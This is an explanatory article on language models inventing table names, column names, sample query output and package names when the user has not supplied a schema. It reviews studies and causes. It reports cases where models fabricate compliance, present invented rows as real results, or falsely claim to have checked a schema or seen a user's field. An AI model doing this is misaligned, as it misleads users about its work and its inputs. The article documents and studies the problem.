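# Invented table schemas and other unsupported detail in language-model answers

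## What is unsupported precision in an answer about a database?

*Unsupported precision* is detail in a language model's answer that is more specific than the request, the supplied context or the model's knowledge justifies. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a request. Many people use assistants that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for technical work, including writing database queries. Users often leave out something the answer depends on, such as the layout of the database, a file or a setting. The model may then fill the gap with table names, column names or sample figures that it has no way of knowing, and present them as fact.

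Research on image descriptions uses a very similar idea. The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) count a description as a hallucination, the field's usual word for made-up content, if it is inaccurate "or more specific than it should be" given the picture. Calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination under this definition, even if the beach really is in Thailand. Naming Paris is acceptable when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, because the picture supports the inference. Similarly, a guessed database column name may turn out to be right and still have had no support when the model wrote it. Support can also be implicit. If a user mentions that a database is a copy of TPC-H, a public benchmark with published column names, the model has good grounds for using those names.

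### Tables, keys and SQL

A relational database keeps its data in tables. *Concepts*, a page in the manual for the widely used database program PostgreSQL, describes a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data, such as whole numbers, text or dates. A shop might have one table with a row for each customer and another with a row for each order.

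A primary key is a column, or group of columns, whose value identifies exactly one row, so no two rows may share a value and no row may lack one. A foreign key connects two tables. It is a column in one table whose values must match values in the other. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* gives the example of an orders table whose product_no column refers to a products table, so the database rejects any order for a product that does not exist. The *schema* is the list of tables, their columns, the columns' types and the links between tables. An *identifier* is the exact name of a table, column or function.

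SQL is the standard language for retrieving data from such a database. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, take the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" and a table named Orders, and give this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

SELECT states what to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE sets the condition that a row must meet. Turning an ordinary question into a query like this is called *text-to-SQL*. The survey formally defines the task as finding the query Q with the highest probability Pr(Q | q, S), where q is the question and S is the schema. Someone who types a question into a chat assistant without describing the database has supplied the question but not the schema.

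### The 90-day query

Suppose a user asks for "customers who have not ordered in the last 90 days" and gives no schema. A model might well write this:

```sql
SELECT customers.customer_id
FROM customers
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM orders
  WHERE orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
    AND orders.order_date >= CURRENT_DATE - 90
);
```

The part in brackets looks for an order by the same customer dated within the last 90 days, and NOT EXISTS keeps only the customers who have no such order. The reasoning is sound. But this company keeps its customers in a table named tbl_acct and its sales in one named sales_hdr. Both tables have an account number, acct_no. The date of a sale is in posted_dt, and a further column, void_flag, marks sales that someone later cancelled. When the user runs the query, PostgreSQL returns an error:

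```text
ERROR: relation "customers" does not exist
```

"Relation" is the mathematical term for a table. A test file in an Apache code repository has the same wording for a made-up table and a matching message for a made-up column. If the user corrects the two table names and reruns the query, it fails again because tbl_acct has no customer_id column.

A database query fails if a column name is only nearly right. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) explain in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* that Oracle, another widely used system, ignores capitalisation but otherwise requires the exact name, so a query for ORDERDATE fails if the column is O_ORDERDATE. The error message does not show where the wrong name came from. pganalyze's *U119*, a help page on the PostgreSQL error, suggests a mistyped name, a connection to the wrong database or a missing prefix. A user who trusts the model's names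 could spend some time looking for a typing mistake when the model invented the name.

Now suppose the user looks up the real names and the model rewrites the query:

```sql
SELECT tbl_acct.acct_no
FROM tbl_acct
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM sales_hdr
  WHERE sales_hdr.acct_no = tbl_acct.acct_no
    AND sales_hdr.posted_dt >= CURRENT_DATE - 90
);
```

This version runs, and it gives the wrong answer. The company does not regard a voided sale as an order, but the query ignores void_flag. Three accounts are enough to show the effect:

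| acct_no | Sales on record | In the query's result? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | Valid sale 20 days ago | No | No |
| 1002 | Valid sale 200 days ago | Yes | Yes |
| 1003 | Valid sale 150 days ago, voided sale 30 days ago | No | Yes |

Account 1003 has bought nothing for five months, but the query leaves it off the list because of the cancelled sale. The user sees plausible account numbers and no warning. A *silent error* is a wrong query that runs and returns a plausible result.

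Adding the condition `sales_hdr.void_flag = 'N'` to the part in brackets looks like an easy repair, but the value `'N'` may be another guess. The company might record the flag as Y and N, as 0 and 1, or in some other way, and a schema normally gives a column's name and type without explaining its codes. Dave and colleagues list converting everyday expressions into exact stored values as a separate difficulty from finding the right column.

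### Four kinds of unsupported detail

The first query failed on *invented identifiers*. Mishra and colleagues use the term *schema hallucination* for a reference to a table, column or function that the database does not have. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) propose that an error in code is an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could fix it without changing what the code is grounded in, and a hallucination otherwise. A wrong boundary in a sorting routine is a bug, since the algorithm is real and the fix is small, while importing a non-existent package is a hallucination, because the import itself has to be removed. By this test "customers" is a hallucination, because the logic around it needs no repair but the right name has to come from outside the query.

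The second query has a different fault, an *unsupported choice among real identifiers*. Every identifier in it exists, but the model treated each row of sales_hdr as an order, which nothing in the request or the schema established. The same fault can arise when one word fits several columns. In an example from Dave and colleagues, "name" might mean an actor's name or a director's name in a film database.

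*Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (Moore, Verma and Dutt, 2026) also separates these faults. It classes unknown tables and columns as "schema contradiction" and valid but unneeded ones as "attribute overanalysis". Altered values have their own category, and surplus joins and clauses count as logic errors. The labels are rough, since a program assigns them by comparing each query with the schema and a reference query. "Schema contradiction" also includes some punctuation issues, and an extra column may do no harm. Most of the rules detect material that a query adds, and none specifically targets a condition that it leaves out, which was the problem with the voided sales.

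A model may also add *invented sample data or output*, such as a few rows of customers with their last order dates, printed below its SQL as if the query had produced them. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied programming conversations with an assistant that could not run code, search the web or open files. When a request assumed one of these abilities, the replies ranged from explicit refusal, which appeared in only a minority of the conversations, to what they call "fabricated compliance". Outside programming, Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave models a viral post with no visible replies and a form with a required field for sentiment, and models filled in the sentiment of replies they had never received. Invented rows are arguably worse than an invented column name, because they look like evidence that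 the query works.

Finally, a model may make *a false claim to have seen something*, such as "I checked your schema". This claim is about the model's own input, so it can be false even when the query is right, as when the model correctly guesses that the company's table is named customers. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, tests for this fault under the name *input hallucination*. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, the term covers claims to have tools that nobody provided and content invented from missing inputs.

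A single comment can turn a poor choice of code into a false claim. Dasu and colleagues discuss code that uses a real function for the wrong purpose. They call it an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and a hallucination if the answer describes behaviour the function lacks. By that distinction, the second 90-day query is an error. Adding the comment "this table already excludes voided sales" would make it a hallucination, even though the SQL that runs would be the same. When the researchers gave 17 models programming requests that no code could satisfy, 43% of the hallucinated answers had code that could compile and run, and only the comments, names or explanation were false. The share may be different for database queries, where a made-up name usually stops the code from running.

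An openly labelled placeholder avoids all four faults:

| Kind of detail | Unsupported version | Labelled version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | `FROM customers`, with no comment | `FROM <your_customer_table>` |
| Choice among real identifiers | Every row of sales_hdr counts as an order, with no comment | "This counts every row as an order. Should it skip rows with void_flag set?" |
| Sample data or output | "The query returns these customers" | "Made-up rows, to show the format" |
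| Claim to have seen something | "I checked your schema" | "I have not seen your schema" |

Whether a name is unsupported precision depends on what the answer claims about it. Even `customers.customer_id` is harmless in a template if the model states that both names are placeholders. Ending with "adjust as needed" is less helpful because it does not tell the reader that every name is a guess. A warning also does not make every answer acceptable. Dasu and colleagues still count a hallucination when a model notes that a package may not exist and then writes code for it anyway. No information from the user could make that code valid, whereas anyone with the schema can complete a template for the 90-day query.

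### Underspecified, ambiguous and unanswerable questions

A question can fail to fit a database in more than one way, and the right response depends on which. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for text-to-SQL systems, defines two of these cases by counting queries. The set f(q, D, K) contains the non-equivalent queries that correctly answer a question q, given a database D and any background knowledge K that comes with it. Two queries are non-equivalent if they would return different results for some possible contents of the database, even if they return the same results on its current contents.

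- A question is *ambiguous* if the set contains at least two queries. "List recent courses" is ambiguous, because nothing fixes how recent a course must be.
- A question is *unanswerable* if the set is empty. "List the administrative staff in the engineering department" is unanswerable on a university database that holds only students, teachers and courses.

The 90-day question could be ambiguous even to someone who can see the whole schema, because it doesn't specify whether to include accounts that have never ordered anything. Read literally, it includes them, as do both queries above, but a marketing team trying to win back lapsed customers may not want them. A request for customers who have not *visited* in the last 90 days could not be answered from the company's two tables, which record sales but not visits.

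Both definitions take the database as given, but the model did not have it in the original request. The question might have exactly one correct query on the company's database, making it neither ambiguous nor unanswerable, and the model still could not work out that query. Such a request is *underspecified*, a term *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses for cases where the user has not given the model enough information to fulfil the request. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an ambiguous request leaves unclear which problem the user means, while an underspecified one states the problem clearly but omits something needed to solve it.

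They also give a formal version. The unknown facts could take different combinations of values. If every combination consistent with what the model already has leads to the same answer, the model has enough information. If the answers differ, the problem is underspecified, and its degree k is the smallest number of unknowns that would always settle the answer. In the 90-day example, the unknowns include the table names, the column names and the treatment of voided sales. Pasting in the schema settles all the names at once but can leave the treatment of voided sales open, which is why the second query was wrong.

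The two sets of definitions do not fully match. Sullutrone and colleagues class "What are my courses?" as ambiguous when the system does not know who is asking, because each possible user gives a different valid query. By Huang and colleagues' distinction, the question seems underspecified, because its meaning is plain but a fact is missing. Similarly, a request for grades as letters is unanswerable in *ABISS* if nothing explains how numbers map to letters, but it becomes answerable once someone supplies the mapping. For a user, the practical question is whether more information would help, which it would in both of these cases but not in the case of the missing administrative staff.

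Huang and colleagues also explain why underspecification is hard to spot. In an ambiguous request, a careful reader can point to the wording that has more than one meaning, such as "recent", but an underspecified request has no such wording. The wording of "Customers who have not ordered in the last 90 days" is clear and complete, and it would be the same with a schema attached. The user can rarely tell what the model lacks, and may assume that any competent answer needs only the question.

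The reply gives no sign that a table or column name was guessed, because a guessed name looks just like a known one. The usual guesses are also common in teaching material. The example table in Dave and colleagues' survey, for instance, has columns named order_id, customer_id and order_date. Models can still notice missing information when asked about it. When Huang and colleagues asked models directly how many facts were missing from incomplete logic problems, the models answered "none" for only 0.6% of them. But users don't normally ask that question, and an early guess carries over into later answers. If the user follows up by asking for each customer's total spending, the model can add an amount column to the orders table it made up, and the new query will be consistent with the rest of the conversation even if it doesn't match the database.

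## How often are guessed table and column names wrong?

In the most direct test so far, published in July 2026, Mishra and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, 500 questions about a database without describing the database. The model had to guess the table and column names, and 488 of its queries (97.6%) did not run. The test used one old model and one database with unusual column names, so this is not a general error rate. Work on newer models suggests that they are better at guessing conventional names but no better at guessing names that follow no pattern.

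### The SAL experiment

The database was TPC-H, the public benchmark mentioned earlier, which describes a supply business in eight tables and 61 columns. Its table names are mostly ordinary words such as ORDERS and CUSTOMER, but every column name starts with an abbreviation of its table's name, so the date of an order is O_ORDERDATE and a customer's number is C_CUSTKEY. The researchers loaded the data into a live Oracle database and wrote 100 simple, 100 medium and 300 complex questions, with a reference query for each. A generated query counted as correct only if it ran and returned the same result as the reference query. The share of queries that pass this test is the *execution accuracy*, although Mishra and colleagues call it "execution-grounded truth".

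The researchers compared four conditions. In the first, the model received only the question. In the second, it also received a schema description that they had written by hand. The other two each used a different version of Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL), a program that reads the table and column names from Oracle's catalogue and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt.

SAL picks tables by keyword. The words "shipdate" and "revenue", for instance, point to LINEITEM, which lists the individual items in each order. The first version only checked whether a keyword was present, and it sometimes left out a table the query needed to connect two others. The second version counts the matches and adds the tables that link directly to the chosen ones. It sends the whole schema if a question looks complex but matches fewer than three tables.

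| Condition | Queries that ran | Correct | Correct, simple | Correct, medium | Correct, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No schema | 12 (2.4%) | 11 (2.2%) | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Hand-written schema | 475 (95.0%) | 310 (62.0%) | logs lost | logs lost | logs lost |
| SAL, first version | 475 (95.0%) | 292 (58.4%) | 92.0% | 87.0% | 37.7% |
| SAL, second version | 487 (97.4%) | 313 (62.6%) | 96.0% | 95.0% | 40.7% |

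The paper's abstract gives the no-schema result as both 2.2% and 12 of 500, which is 2.4%. The figures differ because, in the detailed results, 12 queries ran but only 11 (2.2%) returned the right answer. The researchers say these queries worked because the question happened to name a table.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the table and column names, and their source mattered little. The hand-written description and the second version of SAL differed by only three correct answers, well within the margin of error. With SAL, only 2.6% of queries failed to run. Most of the remaining errors were queries that ran but returned the wrong result. Most of those must have come from the complex questions, since almost all the simple and medium ones succeeded.

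To find out why the no-schema queries failed, the researchers read 50 of the 488. In 41, the model had invented a table or column, such as ORDERS_SUMMARY, and in 7 it had attached a real column to the wrong table. The other 2 contained syntax from another database system. SQL syntax varies slightly between systems. For example, to return only the first ten rows, Oracle needs `FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY`, while PostgreSQL accepts `LIMIT 10`.

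Naming errors therefore account for 96% of the sample, but with only 50 queries, the true share could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The researchers put each failure in a single category, so a query with both an invented column and the wrong dialect would count only once. SAL's prompt also included rules about Oracle's dialect, whereas the no-schema prompt had only the question, so some of the improvement may come from those rules and not from the names.

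The failure rate could be higher or lower on another database. TPC-H puts prefixes on its column names, so a guess of ORDERDATE fails, even though that name is sensible and would work in many databases. But a table called ORDERS is easier to guess than one called sales_hdr, and a private schema can be much larger and less regular than TPC-H.

SAL's own score is probably the more inflated of the two results, because the same team wrote the questions, the keyword lists and the map of links between tables, all with TPC-H in mind. They also ran each condition only once.

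### Counting and repairing invented columns

Mishra and colleagues also give a formal definition of schema hallucination. Let refs(S) be the set of pairs (t, c) in which a query S refers to column c of table t. Let T be the set of tables in the database, and C(t) the set of columns in table t. The query is free of schema hallucinations if and only if

```text
for every (t, c) in refs(S):  t is in T  and  c is in C(t)
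```

The formula leaves out invented functions, although the term covers them too.

The *Hallucination Index* measures how much of a query is invented. It applies to references of the form alias.column, where an alias is a short name that the query gives to a table:

```text
             distinct alias.column references whose column does not exist
Hidx(S)  =  --------------------------------------------------------------
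                       all distinct alias.column references
```

Suppose a model that has seen part of the TPC-H schema writes this query:

```sql
SELECT C.C_NAME, O.O_TOTALPRICE, O.ORDERDATE
FROM CUSTOMER C
JOIN ORDERS O ON C.C_CUSTKEY = O.CUSTOMER_ID;
```

Of the five distinct references, C.C_NAME, O.O_TOTALPRICE and C.C_CUSTKEY exist. O.ORDERDATE and O.CUSTOMER_ID do not, because the actual column names are O_ORDERDATE and O_CUSTKEY. The index is therefore 2/5, or 0.4.

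SAL makes this check before it sends the query to Oracle, and it handles the two mistakes differently. For O.ORDERDATE, it joins the alias and column name with an underscore and looks for the result in the ORDERS table. O_ORDERDATE is there, so SAL can rewrite the reference as O.O_ORDERDATE without calling the model again. If the query had used the alias ORD, this rule would have produced ORD_ORDERDATE, which does not exist, so SAL also has a second rule that matches any column ending in _ORDERDATE.

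Neither rule helps with O.CUSTOMER_ID, so SAL returns the query to the model with a list of corrections. For each invalid reference, the list gives the table it points to and all of that table's valid columns. The model can then use O_CUSTKEY instead, which is listed as a column of ORDERS. Oracle's own error message would only identify the invalid name. SAL allows two such retries.

Of the 313 correct answers from the second version of SAL, 22 depended on an automatic rewrite and 15 on a retry. Without either, execution accuracy would have been 55.2% instead of 62.6%.

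The check covers only columns written with an alias, and it skips any reference whose alias it cannot match to a table. It would not check the first 90-day query, which uses full table names. An index of 0 therefore does not guarantee that a query will run.

The second repair rule could also choose the wrong column on a less regular schema. If a table had both SHIP_DATE and ORDER_DATE, a reference to DATE would match either one. With the wrong column, the query would run and return a wrong answer instead of failing with an error.

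### How guesses compound

Oracle rejects a query if any table or column name in it is wrong, so a model that usually guesses each name correctly can still get most queries wrong. The 90-day query relies on five guesses: two table names, the customer number column in each table, and the order date column. If the user also wants each customer's name, the model has to guess a sixth.

If a query uses n guessed table and column names, and each guess independently has a probability p of being right, the probability that all of them are right is p^n. For six names, this is about 53% if each guess has a 90% chance of being right, and 26% if each has an 80% chance. The model would need to be right about 89% of the time on each of the six names to have an even chance of writing a query that runs.

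Those percentages are only illustrative, but one older study measured how well a model guesses individual column names. In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) hid a quarter of the column names in each table and asked GPT-3.5 to fill them in from what remained. It recovered an average of 33% of the hidden names in 20 databases from Spider, a public text-to-SQL benchmark, and 13% in ten new databases that the researchers had built and kept behind a password. It recovered every hidden name in two of the Spider databases, but never more than 44% in a new one. The researchers concluded that the Spider databases were probably in GPT-3.5's training data.

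This test counted only the exact original name and included columns that a question might never mention, which makes guessing harder than in a user's request. But GPT-3.5 could see three quarters of the columns, while a user who pastes no schema supplies none.

### Guesses that succeed or fail together

The p^n calculation assumes that the chance of getting each name right is independent of the others. This is rarely true, because database designers usually follow a naming convention. A model that knows TPC-H's prefixes will get many of the column names right, while one that doesn't will get nearly all of them wrong.

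In the extreme case, every name in the query depends on the same convention, and the model is either right or wrong about all six:

| Chance that each name is right | All six right, if independent | All six right, if they depend on one convention |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 90% |
| 80% | 26% | 80% |

If each of six names has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how often errors occur together. It is 40% if no two errors ever occur in the same query, because the six 10% chances of failure then add up to 60%. It is 90% if the six names are always right or wrong together. Shared naming conventions move the figure towards 90% because they make errors more likely to occur together. One wrong name is therefore a reason to doubt the others, so a user who finds that the customer table is really called tbl_acct has reason to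 doubt order_date too.

*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps using tools. In one condition, the agents could read a business vocabulary for each database but could not look up the real table and column names, and the prompt told them to infer those names from the vocabulary. This was often easy. For example, the vocabulary entry Album__albumId stood for a column called AlbumId. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 76.8% of 135 tasks this way, compared with 88.4% when it had a tool for looking up the real names.

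The researchers then replaced every table and column name with a code, such as t_8e107 or c_06e4c, and left the data unchanged. Gemini's success rate fell to 22.2% without the lookup tool but was still 87.4% with it, so the renamed databases were no harder to query once the agent could find the names. Gemini's successes without the tool came from vocabulary entries whose sample SQL contained the new codes, not from guessing. On the 24 tasks where the agent's list of tables showed no code, Gemini and two smaller models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, each failed in all 72 runs.

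A stronger model has no advantage when the names are arbitrary, but it does when they follow a pattern. On another set of databases, where a table's full name also includes a project and a dataset, Gemini solved 58.2% of tasks without the lookup tool and Qwen3.5-27B solved 9.6%.

No published test appears to repeat the question-only condition of the SAL experiment on a model from 2026. The study by Khoeurn and colleagues comes closest, but the vocabulary helped their agents a lot, so 76.8% is not a no-schema score. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini on a database with conventional names, but there is little reason to expect much improvement for a company that calls its sales table sales_hdr.

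*How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) also found that GPT-4o-mini restored hidden tables and columns more often when the rest of the schema hinted at them. The model had difficulty with anonymised table names. Agents that explore the database first can look for the names instead of guessing, but invented tables and columns still caused 26.4% of a small model's failures in one setup of a pilot study for *TRUST-SQL* (2026).

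### Invented package names

Models may also invent names for packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name. Python packages come mainly from the public registry PyPI and JavaScript packages from npm, but a model may tell the user to install a package that is in neither. Real package names are public, unlike a company's column names, so a model can learn them in training. Error rates for packages therefore partly measure how well a model remembers public names, whereas the no-schema test measures guesses at names the user never supplied.

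Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study, *We Have a Package for You!*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and collected the names of the packages the code needed, mostly by asking the model that wrote the code to list them. Of the 2.23 million package names they collected, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

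*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of replies contained at least one invented name. The best of the five was no better than GPT-4 Turbo had been. The main change was that the only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, came close to the commercial models, with a rate of 4.8%. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low.

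Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that an average of 24.7% of the Python packages in their output did not exist. For one of the smallest models, the figure was nearly half.

Invented packages are easy to overcount. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, scikit-image is imported as skimage. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some of these correct imports as inventions, and fixing this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on the user's own computer. Its automatic classifier flagged 21.7% of package names as invented, but about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI.

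Many invented names recur when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Different models can also invent the same name. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had made up, and suggests that the models may have learned from the same tutorials, which sometimes refer to a package by an informal name, or may extend a real naming convention too far. Asking the same model again, or asking another one, is therefore an unreliable way to check a name.

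An invented column name normally stops the query from running. An invented package name can be more dangerous, because an attacker can upload a package to PyPI or npm under a name that models tend to make up. A user who follows the model's instructions then installs the attacker's code. This has been rare so far. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, someone registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

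## Why do models guess instead of saying what is missing?

Researchers have proposed four causes. A model learns from its training text which names are common, so it can always guess one. Most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for declining to guess. The people who rate replies during training may prefer a complete answer over a question about what is missing. Finally, a model that can identify missing information when asked about it often answers anyway. Experiments support the first and last causes fairly well. The argument about scoring is mathematically sound, but it's unclear how much of today's guessing it explains. The argument about raters has the least direct evidence.

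### Prediction from convention

Developers usually train an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant using example replies, ratings and automatic scoring.

Pretraining may explain the names in the first 90-day query. Tutorials and public code often use tables called customers and columns called created_at, so a model is likely to produce these names when asked about customers, whatever the user's own tables are called.

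Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse this kind of error mathematically. They relate producing a correct statement to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is correct. Any model can do the judging if it accepts a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that often misjudges statements in this way must also produce many false ones:

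```text
err  ≥  2 × err_iiv  −  |V| / |E|  −  δ
```

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The term err_iiv is the share of statements the model misclassifies in a test set of half valid statements and half errors. V is the set of valid statements, and E the set of plausible errors. For one person's birthday, V holds the right date and "I don't know", and E holds the 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is only about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

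The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A pretrained model's error rate on these should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, contrasts one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar, which models learn well. Table names involve both. Naming conventions recur constantly, but a particular company's choice of tbl_acct is a one-off detail, and if the schema is private it may not be in the training data at all. The model can therefore produce a well-formed, likely name even when it cannot produce the true one.

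However, the theorem applies to a missing schema only by analogy. It assumes that the prompt alone determines whether a reply is right or wrong, but two companies could send the same 90-day request and need different table names. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases, giving the example of a question about phones from a user who meant landlines.

The bound also applies only to models that keep their pretrained probabilities. A system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Convention explains why a model picks "customers" over some other name, but not why it guesses a name at all.

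### Renamed Django fields

A model can follow a naming convention even when the user has supplied a different name. In Django, a Python framework for building websites, a programmer describes each database table as a class with named fields. A user pasted in the classes for a film site, where the field linking films to reviews was called relatedReviews, and asked how to see a film's reviews. In 22 of 30 replies, the model wrote related_reviews instead, following Python's usual style of lower-case words joined by underscores. That code fails because the class has no field with that name. In one of these replies, the model said the user had defined related_reviews, then copied out the user's line, which does not contain that name.

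This case appears in *Sample binary causal claims*, a selection of results from an automated system called CHIVE. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues developed CHIVE at Anthropic and its fellowship programme and describe it in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). CHIVE runs a target model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 replies to each. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways. CHIVE collects 30 new replies after each edit, and a third model counts how many still show the behaviour. The target models all had openly available weights, and the largest was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

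For the Django prompt, the edits had these effects:

| Change to the prompt | Replies that put the field name into the underscore style |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Rename the field xyzFooBar | 0% |
| Make relatedReviews a field for JSON data instead of a link | 0% |
| Put relatedReviews in an ordinary Python class | 0% |
| Put the other field names into the underscore style | 57% |
| Remove two settings that contain the word "reviews" | 47% |
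| Ask for the exact field names | 13% |

The model copied a nonsense name correctly every time, so it could reproduce what the user had written. It changed the name only when there was an obvious conventional version. It also kept the original spelling of mainDirector, a field that links each film to a single director, and of ageClassification, an ordinary text field. A general habit of tidying up names would have changed those too.

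The counts are good evidence about this prompt. With 30 replies per condition, the fall from 73% to 57% could be chance, but the falls to zero could not. The counts can't be used to estimate how often models rename fields in general, because CHIVE investigates only surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of replies. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete, and they use only the measured effects of the edits as evidence.

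The evidence comes from changing prompts, not training data, so the claim that the model learned this habit from Django code is still an inference, though a very natural one. Convention probably has more influence when the user supplies no names, since the model then has nothing to copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures with coded table names, described in the previous section, fit this idea.

Convention can affect data as well as names. In another of CHIVE's cases, a model converting a user's code to MATLAB, a language for numerical work, replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same in other MATLAB prompts, but never when the target language was R or JavaScript.

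### Why guessing pays on most tests

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever it has any chance of being right and never lowers it. In the no-schema test in the previous section, GPT-4o-mini returned the correct result for 2.2% of questions. Under this scoring, those 500 guesses would earn 11 points, and 500 requests for the schema would earn none.

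Now suppose that a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score for answering is

```text
p × 1  −  (1 − p) × c
```

which is greater than zero only if p(1 + c) > c, or

```text
p  >  c / (1 + c)
```

With c = 1, answering pays only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A query often depends on several guessed names, so the requirement for each name is stricter:

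| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Chance needed per name, for six independent names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Any |
| 1 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 80% | 96.3% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 98.4% |

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests should state such a threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. This is the same rule, with the penalty calculated from the threshold. (Their 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does their 2026 paper.) Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark each answer only as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's code changes fix real software faults.

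The 2026 paper gives an example of how this scoring can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. These are the average scores per question when the prompt did not mention the scoring:

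| Model | No penalty: without safeguard | No penalty: with safeguard | Penalty of 1: without safeguard | Penalty of 1: with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With the safeguard, every model scored lower on plain accuracy but higher when errors were penalized. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard.

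It is harder to show that this pressure is why current models guess. Developers don't choose models by accuracy alone, and they don't publish how much weight they give each benchmark. If models were simply following the rules of a test, they should also stop guessing when the rules change. When the researchers stated the scoring in the prompt, models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Either models overestimate their chance of being right, or they have a habit of answering that stating the scoring only partly changes.

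Experiments that change the reward during training come closer to testing cause and effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and learns from their scores. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This shows that a different reward can reduce guessing, but not that benchmark scoring caused it.

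### TrustSQL and penalties for wrong queries

Text-to-SQL researchers penalized wrong queries before Kalai and colleagues' papers appeared. In *TrustSQL*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from four existing datasets covering flights, university courses, hospital records and a mixture of other subjects. Half the questions in each test set have a correct query, and the other half are "infeasible", which means unanswerable. An infeasible question may require a column that doesn't exist, knowledge from outside the database, or a task that SQL can't perform.

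| | The system writes a query | The system abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible question | 1 if correct, −c if wrong | 0 |
| Infeasible question | −c | 1 |

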